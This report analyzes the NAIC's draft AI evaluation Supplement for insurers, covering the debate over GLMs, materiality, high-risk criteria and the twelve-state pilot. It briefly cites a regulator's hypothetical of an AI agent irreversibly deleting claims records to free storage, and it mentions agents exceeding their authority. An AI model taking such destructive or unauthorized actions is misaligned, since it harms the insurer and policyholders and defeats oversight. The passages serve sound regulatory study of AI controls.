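On July 22, 2026, the AI working group invited actuaries R. Dale Hall of the Society of Actuaries, Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society and Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries to discuss GLMs and AI governance. According to the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026), the clearest statement that GLMs are not AI came from a regulator, Gennady Stolyarov of Nevada.

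Stolyarov argued that a GLM's output essentially follows from human choices, because people prescribe its assumptions, structure and input data. True AI, in Stolyarov's view, works in a way that people cannot precisely predict. Stolyarov gave the example that a spreadsheet or a GLM calculates exactly, while a large language model may get only the first few digits of an answer right unless it runs code to do the arithmetic. Stolyarov wanted the NAIC to make the distinction between GLMs and AI more prominent and referred to the definitions in its 2021 survey of car insurers.

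Liu replied that the variability of language models is partly a commercial choice by the companies that build them. A GLM could also become less predictable if an insurer trained it on a data set as large as those used to train language models. The insurer would need shortcuts, such as using only a sample of the data, and a different sample might give a different result.

Stolyarov's argument is a good reason not to treat a GLM like a chatbot, but a weaker reason to separate GLMs from other pricing models. A finished decision tree is also fixed and gives the same driver the same price every time.

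Liu also said that GLMs have "an overhyped reputation for transparency." Once a model has more than about a dozen variables and 100,000 training records, nobody can explain why a coefficient has its particular value, even though anyone can read it. Sadkin added that a decision tree is entirely transparent, because the path goes either left or right at each point. That is true of a single tree, but many insurers' models combine hundreds of trees, and following the path through one tree explains very little about the price.

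Sadkin thought regulators should discuss how much scrutiny a model needs, given how it is used and how well its users understand it, rather than whether a GLM is AI. Academics already class GLMs as machine learning, and the label makes no difference to the consumers the model affects. The European Union's insurance authority, EIOPA, had considered whether to make an exception for GLMs, but Sadkin thought sorting models this way was unnecessary work.

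Hall preferred to place models on a spectrum, with GLMs among the more transparent and explainable. Hall said validating a GLM is almost like turning in math homework, because the actuary can show the data, the calculations and the predictive value. For generative AI, Hall would ask the insurer to show how the developer trained the model and whether its output is reliable and consistent over repeated runs.

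Some of the most useful comments addressed questions that the label does not settle. Liu pointed out that regulators can test different kinds of models in the same way. One such test is a lift chart, which typically sorts policyholders by predicted cost and compares the predictions with each group's actual cost. The chart has the same format whether the predictions came from a GLM or a neural network.

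Liu was equally concerned about the data. Two decades ago, when the industry was debating the use of credit information, reports indicated that the information could be wrong roughly 30% of the time. Liu also gave the example of an insurer that uses satellite images to assess a roof. The homeowner would want to know that the insurer had looked at the right house and to have a chance to contest the result. Even a correctly calculated GLM will produce the wrong price if the image shows the neighbor's roof.

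Houdek then passed on a question about whether a hybrid model could look like a GLM but use AI to find some of its data. Liu said such approaches exist, because a company may run a simple model in production but use AI to train it. Liu had not seen rate filings that asked to use whatever values such a process produced, but said insurers do use AI-trained GLMs outside ratemaking. This is a serious problem for a blanket exclusion, because Stolyarov's argument depends on humans setting a model's structure, and an insurer could call a model a GLM even if they had not.

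### What rate filings already cover

The practical case for leaving GLMs out is that regulators already review them. When a property and casualty insurer files a rate model, the state can refer it to a team of specialists at the NAIC. The NAIC's *Can Gen AI Review a Pricing GLM?* explains that the service is free to states that sign a confidentiality agreement. The filing must contain comprehensive documentation, and the team's manual includes a checklist for GLMs. The state makes the final decision, and other states that signed the agreement can read the team's report. An insurer that has been through this review could reasonably object to explaining the same model again in an examination.

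The objection holds only for models in rate filings. The repair-cost GLM at Millbrook Auto, the fictional insurer in the earlier examples, helps determine what a policyholder receives after an accident. Millbrook does not use the model to set rates, so it would not include it in a rate filing. The same is true of a GLM that flags suspicious claims or chooses whom to target with advertising. Houdek made this point to the panel when explaining why the question was still open.

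Karin Gyger of the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade group, suggested excluding algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions, according to December 2025 minutes that the NAIC (2026) included in the papers for a later meeting. The ACLI also thought it reasonable to let insurers give approximate counts, since one AI system may serve several operations.

Both ideas have some merit. Insurers have many small tools that only assist their staff, and counting them exactly would take a lot of work for little benefit. But the exclusion would have left out Millbrook's repair-cost model, because an adjuster approves every estimate, even if only after a quick look. In version 5.0, the NAIC instead counted models that advise a human among those with direct consumer impact.

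### How version 5.0 treats GLMs

The NAIC classifies GLMs as a machine learning technique and machine learning as part of AI, so it did not adopt Stolyarov's position on the label. It adds that GLMs are "not without risk" of causing unfair discrimination and need effective governance like other models. But Exhibit A has separate columns for GLMs, and the NAIC explains that it asks about specific models so that regulators can choose which ones to focus on.

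This is a good compromise because the table also has a row for each area of the business. A regulator can leave out the GLMs in the ratemaking row, which the department has probably seen in filings, and still ask about those in the claims row. Excluding all GLMs would have removed both. But each state makes this choice for itself, so an insurer may have to explain its GLMs in one state and not in another.

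Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*, from September 17, 2026, presented the change as a broadening of the pilot. NAIC staff described it more modestly in their summary of changes, saying they had added guidance on machine learning, with GLMs as an example, and allowed regulators to limit an inquiry once they have the answers to Exhibit A. Both descriptions are fair, because the new text makes it harder for insurers to leave GLMs off the form but also lets regulators ignore them more easily afterwards.

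The definition of an AI model, which NAIC staff based on federal language, supports the NAIC's reading. Under that definition, a model can learn from data through statistical techniques as well as machine learning, and it includes "learned parameters." The 1.25 multiplier in the rating example is a learned parameter.

The definition of an AI system does not mention learning. Suppose an insurer's claims software has a fixed rule to reject any claim that arrives more than 60 days after the accident. The software makes decisions about consumers without a human, so it arguably counts as an AI system, but it contains no AI model because nothing in it learned from data. The insurer would count it in the second column of Exhibit A and enter nothing for it in the six model columns. Exhibits C and D are mainly about models, so the examiner would have to ask about the rule separately.

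All these definitions come from the August draft. The NAIC's *2026 Charges* (2026) page lists further public discussions of the Supplement on October 8 and November 2, and a working group session at the Fall National Meeting on November 16.

### Materiality, inherent risk and unlawful harm

The NAIC took its idea of materiality from financial examinations. An examiner checking whether an insurer can pay its claims needs to find errors large enough to change the assessment of the company's finances, but does not need to investigate every small one.

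Materiality thresholds tend to rise with the size of the insurer, because it takes a bigger loss to change an examiner's view of a bigger company. But losing $50 matters as much to a policyholder at a large insurer as at a small one. At Millbrook, where the threshold is $5 million, 100,000 people would each have to lose $50 before the total became material. At an insurer with a threshold of $100 million, two million people would have to lose that much.

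An insurer also has to decide what kind of failure to compare with the threshold. At the August meeting, Stolyarov contrasted a chatbot that gives a customer false information, which an employee can correct, with an AI agent that irreversibly deletes the company's claims records to free up storage space. The agent makes no decisions about consumers, so it would not appear in the consumer columns. It would appear in the financial columns if its owner considered the worst thing it could do, but it might not if the owner thought only about everyday errors.

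Inherent risk has a similar financial origin. Its definition refers to economic loss without specifying whose, but in a solvency examination the obvious reading is the insurer's. A model that sets claim payments too low saves the insurer money, at least until the insurer has to pay claimants the difference. An insurer could therefore, in good faith, rate such a model's inherent risk as low.

The term "Adverse Consumer Outcome" covers only consumer harm that breaks the rules the insurance department enforces. This limit is reasonable because the department enforces the law and has no general power over prices it dislikes. But the limit can make it awkward to choose what to examine, since an examiner often cannot tell whether a model's decisions broke the law until after examining them. The NAIC partly avoids this problem in Exhibit C by asking about models that *could* cause such an outcome.

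Direct consumer impact is the broadest of these tests. It has no dollar threshold and does not require a breach of the law or harm. The NAIC notes that the term has "less applicability" to internal analytics and back-office tools that do not materially affect a specific consumer.

### An invented test: 20,000 people who lose $50 each

Suppose Millbrook's claims department adds another model, which sets how many days of car rental the company will pay for while a policyholder's car is being repaired. No employee reviews the result. Because of an error, the model ends the rental one day too early for 20,000 claimants in a year. Each pays $50 for the extra day, so together they lose $1 million.

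| Test | Who sets it | Result for the rental model (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct consumer impact | The NAIC, by definition | Counts, because the model determines what a claimant receives |
| Material financial impact | The regulator, or the insurer if it discloses its threshold | Does not count, because $1 million is below Millbrook's $5 million |
| Inherent risk | The insurer's assessment, under the NAIC's definition | Could be low, because the error costs Millbrook little |
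| Adverse Consumer Outcome | State law | Depends on what the policy promised and what the claims law requires |
| High risk | The insurer's criteria | Could be low, moderate or high |

The consumer columns require Millbrook to count the model, which raises its entry for "other models" with direct consumer impact from two to three. But an examiner cannot learn from the count that one of the models is wrong, or that it handles thousands of claims a year.

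The next chance to notice the problem is the inventory, where Millbrook describes the model's impact on consumers in its own words. An examiner looking into claims would probably take an interest if the description were "Determines length of rental cover for all repair claims," but might not if it were "Administers rental benefit." The closest question to one about scale concerns high-volume transactions, but it is in the narrative version of Exhibit B, so a regulator who sends only the checklist will not ask it.

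The small loss could go unnoticed in Exhibit C, which covers high-risk models. The NAIC tells insurers that materiality "should be a consideration" in determining the level of risk, which brings the dollar threshold back into a decision about consumers. Millbrook could rate the model low-risk because $1 million is well below its threshold and $50 is not much money. An examiner who then asked only about models rated high-risk would never ask about it.

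The NAIC includes "material consumer impact" among the reasons to treat a model as high-risk. The phrase would suit this case well, but version 5.0 does not define it. Its definition of materiality refers to the insurer's financial position, which is a poor guide to how many customers lost money.

The model might still count under the legal test. If Millbrook's policies promised a rental car until the repair was finished, ending the rental a day early could break the state's law on claims settlement. The model could then cause an Adverse Consumer Outcome, regardless of the amount involved. If the policies let Millbrook set a reasonable limit, the answer is less clear, and the examiner would have to check their wording.

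If Millbrook fills in the form correctly, the separate consumer columns therefore ensure that an examiner learns of the model, but not that anyone looks at it closely. A regulator could reduce that risk by asking how many people each model with direct consumer impact affected in the past year and what amount was typically at stake for each person. The NAIC allows states to customize the exhibits, so this would not require a new draft.

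### Who should set the criteria for high risk

Commenters asked for a definition of "high-risk," or guidance on it, well before version 5.0, according to a summary of responses from the NAIC (2025). The summary lists Pennsylvania, Connecticut and consumer representatives among those who raised questions about materiality and risk assessment. The regulators answered that companies' own assessments would drive the process "at this stage," and that they would request information to understand those assessments. In version 5.0, the insurer still sets the criteria for "high-risk."

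Consumer advocates criticized the NAIC's AI work more broadly at around the same time. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, 2025) reported that they called it "devoid of any guidance" and that critics saw the NAIC's approach as a sign that it was too close to the industry. The lack of a common standard for high risk gives that criticism some support. An insurer has a reason to rate its models as low-risk if a high rating invites more questions, and two insurers can rate the same model differently without either breaking a rule.

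The argument against a fixed list is that it would soon be out of date. Sadkin warned the July panel that overly prescriptive frameworks cannot adapt, and urged regulators to rely on strong principles. Houdek replied that the working group had discussed the same concern because the technology changes so quickly. In August, Joshua Hershman of Connecticut asked whether regulators should distinguish governance tools by level of risk or by type of AI. Imsirovic of AM Best answered that the use and the stakes should determine how much governance a system needs, a standard that is also hard to write as a list of model types.

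Letting the insurer decide first is reasonable because it knows its models and the examiner doesn't. But the NAIC could have kept that arrangement and still set a minimum, such as telling insurers to treat any model as high-risk if it decides claims without human review and affects more than a certain number of people. The rental model would then have gone into Exhibit C whatever Millbrook thought of it. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, as a materiality threshold is too.

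Version 5.0 moved slightly away from this. Staff removed the definition of "Degree of Potential Harm to Consumers," the Model Bulletin's term for how severe the economic effect on a consumer might be, and gave no reason in their NAIC summary. The same revision added definitions of materiality and material financial impact, so the draft now has more detail about the size of an insurer's loss than a policyholder's.

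The revision also explicitly lists several requests that staff said the previous version had only implied, including the request for a model inventory. An examiner can now compare an insurer's account of how it assesses risk with the ratings it gave its models, and ask why a model that decides claims has a low risk rating.

At the July meeting, Jason Lapham of Colorado suggested that regulators also find out which models an insurer had rejected or kept away from certain tasks, and why. If an insurer's criteria have never stopped or restricted a model, its models may be very good, or its criteria may be too easy to pass. Exhibit C covers only models already in use, so an examiner who wants to know about rejected models has to ask.

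## How twelve states tested the Supplement and how the draft changed

Regulators in twelve states began testing the questionnaires on insurers in March 2026, eight months after the NAIC published its first draft. By the end of August the NAIC had reached version 5.0, and it planned two more versions before a vote in November.

| Draft | Date | What the NAIC did or planned |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | July 2025 | Published it for comment |
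| Version 2.0 | November 2025 | Asked for line edits by December 2 |
| Version 4.0 | March 2026 | Gave it to the pilot states to use with insurers |
| Version 5.0 | End of August 2026 | Opened it for comment throughout September |
| Version 6.0 | October 2026 (planned) | A 14-day comment period |
| Version 7.0 | November 2026 (planned) | A vote at the Fall National Meeting |

### The drafts before the pilot

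The NAIC wanted the first draft to help regulators identify harm to consumers, assess a company's financial risk, judge its controls and learn what types of data it used. The draft already let each company define which of its AI systems were high-risk, so that choice has been in dispute since the project began.

On November 19, 2025, the working group asked for more comments, marked as edits to the text, by December 2. According to NAIC minutes, the group compiled the responses in a comparison chart and discussed them in detail at the Fall National Meeting in Hollywood, Florida. The session ran from 8 a.m. to noon on Sunday, December 7, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2025). *NAIC Report 2025 Fall National Meeting* (Tam, Curtiss and Khajaei, 2025) listed it among the week's highlights.

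Hilton, in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*, reported heavy criticism from trade groups. Regulators accepted that the text needed more drafts but remained committed to starting a pilot in 2026.

One later edit changed the standard insurers must meet. In version 2.0, insurers must demonstrate to regulators that "adequate oversight mechanisms" are in place. A marked-up draft from February 2026 replaced "adequate" with "appropriate risk-based," and version 5.0 keeps that wording. An insurer can now argue more easily that a low-risk tool needs only light oversight. The change also brings the text closer to the Model Bulletin, under which an insurer's controls should match the risk its AI poses.

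The group continued editing the draft in meetings on February 9 and 17, 2026, and heard from interested parties at the first meeting, according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). The pilot states started using the edited draft in March.

### Who took part

The twelve states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Eight had issued the Model Bulletin. California and Colorado have their own rules or guidance on insurers' AI, and Florida and Louisiana have neither.

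Several of these states also led the drafting. Houdek of Wisconsin chaired the working group in 2026, with Doug Ommen of Iowa and Mary Block of Vermont as vice chairs. Michael Humphreys of Pennsylvania was chair when the group met in November 2025, according to the NAIC (2025) minutes. It makes sense for the people who wrote the questions to try them first, but they and their staff presumably already knew what each question meant. An examiner in a state that had no part in the drafting would have to work that out from the text.

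The pilot states also had a lot of help. The NAIC's February plan (2026) called for monthly meetings, but the states ended up talking nearly every week. Coral Manning of the Wisconsin department told the working group on June 1 that the regulators had received several training sessions on data science, compliance and governance, and that the training would continue through the summer. Examiners who use the finished Supplement in 2027 may not have a weekly call where they can ask what an answer means.

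Trade groups asked in a joint letter for the pilot to be voluntary, but regulators decided which companies would receive inquiries. Manning said in June that the pilot states had identified most of these companies and notified many of them, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). Whether a company could decline would depend on the legal authority its state cited. An insurer can hardly opt out of a formal examination, but it may have more freedom to decline a separate questionnaire.

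The number of insurers in the pilot is uncertain. Hilton reported that Ommen said at the December 2025 session that ten companies were set to participate. That would be fewer than one per state, but the NAIC did not settle the list of states until the following year. Manning's update in June and Houdek's in August gave no figure and did not describe how the states had chosen the companies, so it is hard to know whether the pilot covered small insurers, which may have no AI specialists to fill in the forms, or mostly large ones that already had an inventory.

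### Examinations in some states, questionnaires in others

The states tested the Supplement in different ways. Some added its questions to a market conduct or financial examination they had already planned. Others sent them as a separate questionnaire outside the usual examination process, and some did both. Each state could also change the questions or add its own.

The states also moved at different speeds. By June 1, all twelve had sent inquiries or were sending them, but some companies had received nothing because their state was waiting for an examination to begin. Other states were reviewing answers to Exhibit A, on how much AI a company uses, or Exhibit B, on how it governs that AI. At least one had gone on to Exhibit C, which covers individual high-risk models. The NAIC warned in its timeline that some states might not finish by September 30.

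This flexibility was realistic, because states will also use the finished Supplement in different ways, but it made the pilot's results much harder to compare. Suppose an insurer in one state reports 40 AI models and a similar insurer in another reports 12. The second insurer may have fewer models, or its state may have asked about only one line of business, reworded the question, or sent a questionnaire that the company took less seriously than an examination.

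The method also affects what a state can learn. In an examination, regulators can check a company's answers against its claim files and contracts. A state that sends only a questionnaire learns whether the company understood the questions and how long its answers are, but has little to check those answers against.

Insurers had reasons to be careful in both cases. Mondaq's legal advice for companies, *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, describes a pilot request as an "early exam-style inquiry" that could influence where regulators look next. The advice is sensible, but a company that follows it will probably have its lawyers review each answer, and regulators might then learn less about which questions an ordinary compliance employee finds confusing.

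Each state asked its pilot companies to complete a separate NAIC survey about taking part, with responses due by September 30. The NAIC planned to use the first responses in version 5.0 and the rest in version 6.0. Its August list of changes refers to feedback from the pilot but doesn't separate insurers' survey responses from regulators' reports or give the number of responses.

### What regulators and insurers found difficult

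Most of the problems found by June were about wording. Manning said the drafters needed to tighten the definitions and the language on materiality, and to clarify what information was requested in Exhibit A. They also had to explain the difference between an "AI program" and a "governance program," two terms that did not fit well with the Model Bulletin. Manning also said the states had been able to adapt the draft to individual companies.

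Lindsey Stephani of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies said insurers were reporting similar problems and wanted clearer definitions and a narrower scope. She also asked whether predictive models and models based on fixed rules would count as AI. Manning replied that the pilot states were still collecting comments and had not yet discussed the broader questions among themselves, but would consider written suggestions for the next draft.

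Fred Karlinsky, a lawyer at Greenberg Traurig, said on a panel at the same meeting that there was confusion about how the draft fit into a market conduct examination, and that companies may not be able to identify all of their AI models. The questionnaire begins with a request for a count, which such companies could not give accurately. Better wording would not help a company that has bought software for ten departments without tracking which products contain a model.

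Mary Jane Wilson-Bilik of Eversheds Sutherland had heard from companies that some questions for financial examinations seemed to be about consumer protection, which made them wonder whether one document could serve both purposes. She also said the draft sometimes used "model" and "system" interchangeably, and suggested that it might need to address agentic AI specifically. An agent can exceed its authority, and one error can cause others in connected systems.

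Eric Ellsworth, who represents consumers at the NAIC, described a "nobody home" issue. A policyholder's problem may involve several departments and vendors, and no one involved may know enough about the whole system to solve it. Ellsworth wanted companies to have someone available with the authority to solve such problems. Wilson-Bilik pointed to a Colorado law that requires companies to designate a trained person who can override consequential automated decisions.

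Version 5.0 covers only part of Ellsworth's concern. Depending on the version of Exhibit B, an insurer may have to explain whether a human is in the loop or how it tracks complaints about AI. But an adjuster who approves a model's estimates is in the loop even if the policyholder cannot reach that person. None of the standard questions covers whether a consumer can reach someone with the authority to change a decision, though a regulator could add one that does.

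At the August meeting, Ommen said that a number of regulators were getting different responses from companies, and asked Imsirovic of AM Best whether insurers were starting to write down their procedures. Imsirovic answered that the rating agency learned most of what it knew from conversations and had not seen much documentation. AM Best has no formal process for collecting this information, so his answer is weak evidence about the industry. But it suggests one reason the pilot answers varied, since a company without a written procedure has to compose a new explanation each time a regulator asks.

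Regulators were generally happy with the pilot. The August minutes from the NAIC (2026) show that Nicole Crockett of Florida attributed its effectiveness to the states' continued engagement and collaboration. Houdek had said in June that engagement from regulators and companies was very positive. These comments are about how well people worked together, and they came from officials running the test.

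### A new name and a longer form

In July 2026 the NAIC stopped calling the document the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. PYMNTS reported that the working group wanted to reduce confusion about the document's purpose. The old name suggested that the tool could give regulators a verdict on an AI system, while "supplement" makes it clearer that examiners still rely mainly on their handbooks. In a summary of the August meeting, the NAIC (2026) mistakenly gave the old name as both the current title and the former one.

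Version 5.0 addressed many of the problems from the spring.

| Problem | Change in version 5.0 |
|---|---|
| Unclear difference between an "AI program" and a "governance program" | Exhibit B now focuses on the AIS Program, with a definition based on the Model Bulletin |
| "Model" and "system" used interchangeably | Separate definitions, and separate columns in Exhibit A |
| Vague language on materiality | A definition from the financial examiners' handbook, and a threshold that the regulator sets or the insurer discloses |
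| Unclear requests for information in Exhibit A | An explicit list of requests, including a model inventory |
| Consumer questions in financial examinations | Separate counts of models that affect consumers and models that affect the insurer's finances |
| No specific treatment of agentic AI | A definition, and a column that agentic models share with generative ones |

The separate counts are a good answer to Wilson-Bilik's question about using one document for two purposes, because a financial examiner can ignore the consumer columns. The shared column for generative and agentic models is less helpful, because a chatbot that drafts letters and an agent that issues payments each add one to the same total, although the agent can do far more damage before anyone notices.

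The NAIC also left companies and regulators to sort out some of the confusion between models and systems. In the instructions for Exhibit C, it tells companies to talk to the regulator if they think an answer should describe the whole system rather than the model, or the other way round.

Insurers had asked for a narrower scope. NAIC staff made it clearer that a regulator can stop after Exhibit A, but the form got longer. Exhibit A now collects more detail on types of models, and Exhibit B has new questions about explainability, materiality and the oversight of vendors' models. Whether an insurer does less work under version 5.0 than under version 4.0 therefore depends mostly on how much of the form the regulator leaves out.

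The text was still rough in places. In the guidance on risk assessment, the sentence about what regulators want from companies was missing a verb, so it was unclear whether regulators may, should or must ask for ratings of inherent risk.

### Duplicate questions

During the pilot, states coordinated their requests to companies in the same insurance group so that subsidiaries would not receive duplicates. This was fairly easy with twelve states that talked every week, but it would be harder with fifty.

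The coordination also applied only to the pilot. In its February plan, the NAIC noted that participating states could still take other regulatory action on AI, and at least two of the twelve have since started their own projects. California announced a survey of insurers' AI use and governance, the role of vendors, and AI's effect on their operations. Responses are due December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will use the responses and a December 15 public workshop to decide whether it needs more safeguards or guidance.

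Much of that overlaps with Exhibits A and B, so an insurer that completed the exhibits for California this summer may now have to describe its governance to the same department again. California may have good reasons for a separate survey, since a survey can reach insurers that were not in the pilot and ask about state-specific matters.

Connecticut proposed that insurers be required to conduct ongoing testing of their AI in underwriting and claims and to have a way to halt unauthorized actions by AI, according to Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. This goes further than the Supplement, in which companies are only asked to describe whatever testing they do.

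### What a pilot like this can test

The pilot was a good way to find out whether insurers could understand the questions. If several companies ask what "governance program" means, the drafters know they have to change the term, even without a random sample or a control group. The pilot could also show whether companies had the information they needed to answer. If most of them cannot name the source of a vendor's data, for instance, regulators have to get that information elsewhere.

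The test could also have measured the burden on companies. Insurers' main complaint is the amount of work, and the simplest way to assess it would be to ask each company how many hours it spent on each exhibit. Neither the June nor the August update included such a figure. Without one, regulators and trade groups can keep disagreeing about the burden.

The pilot was not set up to show whether the Supplement helps examiners find harm. To test that, regulators would need to know which insurers had a harmful model, then check whether the answers led examiners to those companies. In a hypothetical test, regulators could choose 20 insurers whose claims they have already examined thoroughly, including five that underpaid claims because of a faulty model. All 20 would complete the exhibits, and examiners who do not know the earlier results would use the answers to pick companies for a closer look.

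If the examiners pick four of the five companies with a faulty model and three of the other 15, the exhibits are working well, because the examiners have selected 80% of the insurers with a problem and only 20% of those without one. But if they pick four of the five and 12 of the other 15, they have selected 80% of both groups. They would still have found four faulty models, but the answers did not help them tell the two groups apart.

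A test like this would be slow and expensive, and regulators could reasonably adopt a set of optional questions without waiting for it. After adoption, they could get some of the same information cheaply by recording which answers led to further work and what the examiners found. The twelve pilot states could begin with the companies they have already questioned, particularly in states that used the exhibits during a full examination.

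Another limit is that not all the companies tested the current text. Those that responded in the spring completed version 4.0, before the NAIC redesigned the table in Exhibit A and added the explicit request for a model inventory. The NAIC planned to base version 5.0 on feedback received by August 1, two months before the pilot was due to end. Regulators and staff had therefore reviewed most of the changes in version 5.0, but the insurers that had already responded had not tested them.

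### The fall drafts and the planned vote

The fall schedule was tight. Comments on version 5.0 were due on September 29 and the company survey closed the next day, so commenters could not consider the full survey results. The NAIC planned to use the comments and survey results in version 6.0, then allow 14 days for comments on that version. If the changes were large, a trade association would find it difficult to collect its members' views and agree on a letter in two weeks. The drafters would then have only a few days in early November for what Manning called quick revisions.

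*NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026) listed the Fall National Meeting for November 14 to 17 in Dallas. The AI working group planned to consider version 7.0 at its session on November 16. If the group approved it, the text would still have to go to the H Committee.

The outcome of that session is unconfirmed. As of December 5, the NAIC's *Exposure Document Index* listed no draft of the Supplement as open for comment, which is consistent with either adoption or a decision to postpone the vote and continue drafting. An insurer that receives the questionnaires now should therefore check which version its regulator is using. The index also shows that the vendor framework went out for another round of comments on November 16.

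Revisions would continue after adoption. The NAIC planned in its timeline to use lessons from the pilot in "future iterations" also, and the states that finished late may still have findings to add.

Houdek will not lead that work. He stepped down as Wisconsin's insurance commissioner on December 4, according to Insurance Journal's *Wisconsin Insurance Commissioner Houdek Stepping Down* (2026). Deputy commissioner Rebecca Easland is filling in, and governor-elect David Crowley can appoint a permanent successor. The working group's next chair will be its third since November 2025.

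## What would show that an insurer's AI controls work

An insurer can list the right document names and page numbers in Exhibit B even if its employees ignore those documents. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spent much of his August 13, 2026, talk to the AI working group on how to tell whether employees follow such documents. He told regulators that the talk was for discussion only. According to NAIC minutes, it did not change AM Best's rating criteria or create a formal assessment of AI governance.

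Coverager's *7 Takeaways from the Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group* (2026) summarizes the talk's main distinction between documentary governance, where an insurer answers questions with policies, and operational governance, where it answers them with evidence. Evidence here means a record of something the insurer did, such as a log entry, a repeated test or a decision that an employee changed. The account comes from a company that sells software for writing claims letters, but it largely agrees with the minutes.

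### Predictive, generative and agentic AI

Imsirovic divided insurers' AI into three kinds. One is predictive AI, which scores, ranks or flags things, as in pricing models and claims triage. Its control problems are familiar from older statistical models. The insurer has to know whether it tested the model properly, whether the model is fair, and whether its performance is changing.

Generative AI output can sound confident when it is wrong. An insurer that uses generative AI has to keep sensitive information secure and find out what changes when a vendor updates the underlying model. It should also know which prompts its staff and software use, because the output is harder to explain without them.

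Agentic AI can update a system or move work to the next step without waiting for a person. The insurer therefore needs to control what the agent can access, record what it does, decide where a person steps in, and be able to stop or reverse its actions.

An agent that pays claims may rely on a predictive fraud score and a generated summary, so it can have the problems of all three types and needs all three sets of controls. But these categories don't measure how much harm a system can do. A predictive model that decides who gets insurance can do more harm than an agent that looks up branch opening hours.

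### Five factors, applied to two claims tools

Imsirovic used five factors to judge the stakes: the importance of the decision, the system's autonomy, how well the insurer can explain a result, how quickly the system can change, and how much the insurer depends on third parties. The table applies them to two invented tools, one that summarizes claim files for an adjuster and an agent that routes and pays claims.

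| Factor | Summary tool | Claims-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the decision | Indirect: a missing fact could change what the adjuster pays | Direct: the agent determines what the claimant receives |
| Autonomy | Low: the adjuster decides | High: nobody approves each payment |
| Explainability | The adjuster can compare the summary with the file | The insurer has to reconstruct the agent's steps from a log |
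| Speed of change | Sudden, if the vendor updates the model | Also sudden, and the insurer can change it further by adding tools or permissions |
| Dependence on third parties | Probably high, if a vendor supplies the language model | Probably higher, if outside payment and data services are also involved |

Imsirovic thought an insurer needs stronger governance when a decision matters more and when the AI system is more autonomous, changes faster, relies more on third parties or produces results that are harder to explain. He put AI agents that pay claims or make underwriting decisions in the group that needs the strongest governance. An AI agent that only processes narrowly defined changes to existing policies may need less.

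He placed claim summaries in between. A person still makes the decision, but the summary matters enough that this person needs enough information, time and authority to question it. Spencer Sadkin of the American Academy of Actuaries had been less worried in July, saying that an adjuster can check the 10 or 20 notes behind a summary, which reduces the need for stronger governance, according to minutes from the NAIC (2026). That is true if adjusters open the notes, but insurers buy summary tools largely so that adjusters don't have to read them.

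Version 5.0 is closer to Sadkin's view, since the summary tool stays out of the consumer columns in Exhibit A.

### An inventory that the company uses

Imsirovic named four areas in which an insurer should be able to show more than a policy. The first is its AI inventory, which should record which decisions each system affects and how much the system can do on its own. According to NAIC minutes of the June meeting, Michael David Ruiz of the consulting firm Deloitte said an inventory should also distinguish between generative AI, agents and simpler rules-based tools, and document which systems depend on one another.

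An inventory of AI systems proves only that the insurer knows about the systems on it, but the inventory's revision history can prove that the insurer uses it. For example, an entry from May might show that the insurer raised a chatbot's risk level after deciding to let it change customers' addresses, and that somebody reviewed the chatbot again before it could do so. An inventory that the compliance department assembled the week before an examination would have no such entries.

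In version 5.0, the NAIC requests an inventory but not the inventory's history. The items it lists don't include how autonomous each model is or what the model can access. An examiner can learn something about autonomy from other parts of the Supplement, but only by sending the narrative version of Exhibit B or choosing the model for Exhibit C.

### Monitoring that leads to action

A validation report proves that somebody tested a model on a particular date, and regular monitoring reports prove that the company kept measuring it. Neither proves that anyone would act on a bad result. Imsirovic called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. If a predictive model drifts, he would look for a changed threshold, a limit on the model's use or additional human review.

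Millbrook Auto, the fictional insurer from the earlier examples, compares its repair estimates with the final bills every quarter. Suppose its policy is to act when estimates average more than 5% below the bills. The gap was 2% in March and 7% in June. The policy and the two reports show that Millbrook noticed the problem. A July instruction sending every estimate above $3,000 to a senior adjuster would show that it responded. If the gap fell to 3% in September, the response probably helped, although cheaper parts could also explain the improvement.

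Exhibit C requires Millbrook to discuss its testing and monitoring and give the date of the last test. It could do both truthfully by describing the quarterly comparison, without mentioning the June result. The narrative version of Exhibit B comes closer to revealing that result, because it covers how the company finds and resolves errors. To get the record itself, an examiner should ask when a result last crossed a threshold and what the company did next.

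### Human review

When Imsirovic asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. A written procedure can prove that the company assigned someone to review the output. To show that the review works, Imsirovic wanted an example of a person challenging a result, changing it or stopping the process. Coverager adds that a review may be a mere formality if nobody ever rejects anything.

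But a single example is easy to find, and a company will choose a good one. The share of results that reviewers change is more informative, but only alongside a separate measure of how often the model is wrong. Suppose Millbrook's adjusters changed 600 of its 60,000 estimates last year, or 1%. If the final repair bills show that 700 of the model's estimates were badly wrong, the adjusters may have caught most of them. If 6,000 were badly wrong, they caught at most 10%. An insurer could also add deliberately wrong estimates to the queue and count how many the adjusters notice.

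Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Henry Liu of the Casualty Actuarial Society told the July panel that different examiners may decide the same claim differently. At the H Committee's August meeting, its chair, Michael Yaworsky of Florida, described a health insurer that compared its usual claims process with a nearly fully automated one. He said the automated process was more accurate and had better outcomes, but most people he had discussed it with still preferred substantial human involvement.

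Jim DeMarco of Microsoft replied with the example of a car insurer that used AI to take customers' first reports of a claim. The system responded well, but 35% of customers immediately asked for a representative, evidently for reasons other than accuracy. An insurer may have a good reason to keep employees in the process to reassure customers, but it should not present those employees to an examiner as a control on the model's errors without evidence that they catch any.

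Version 5.0's question about a human in the loop does not cover how often reviewers change a result or how much time they have for each one.

### Vendor updates and agents

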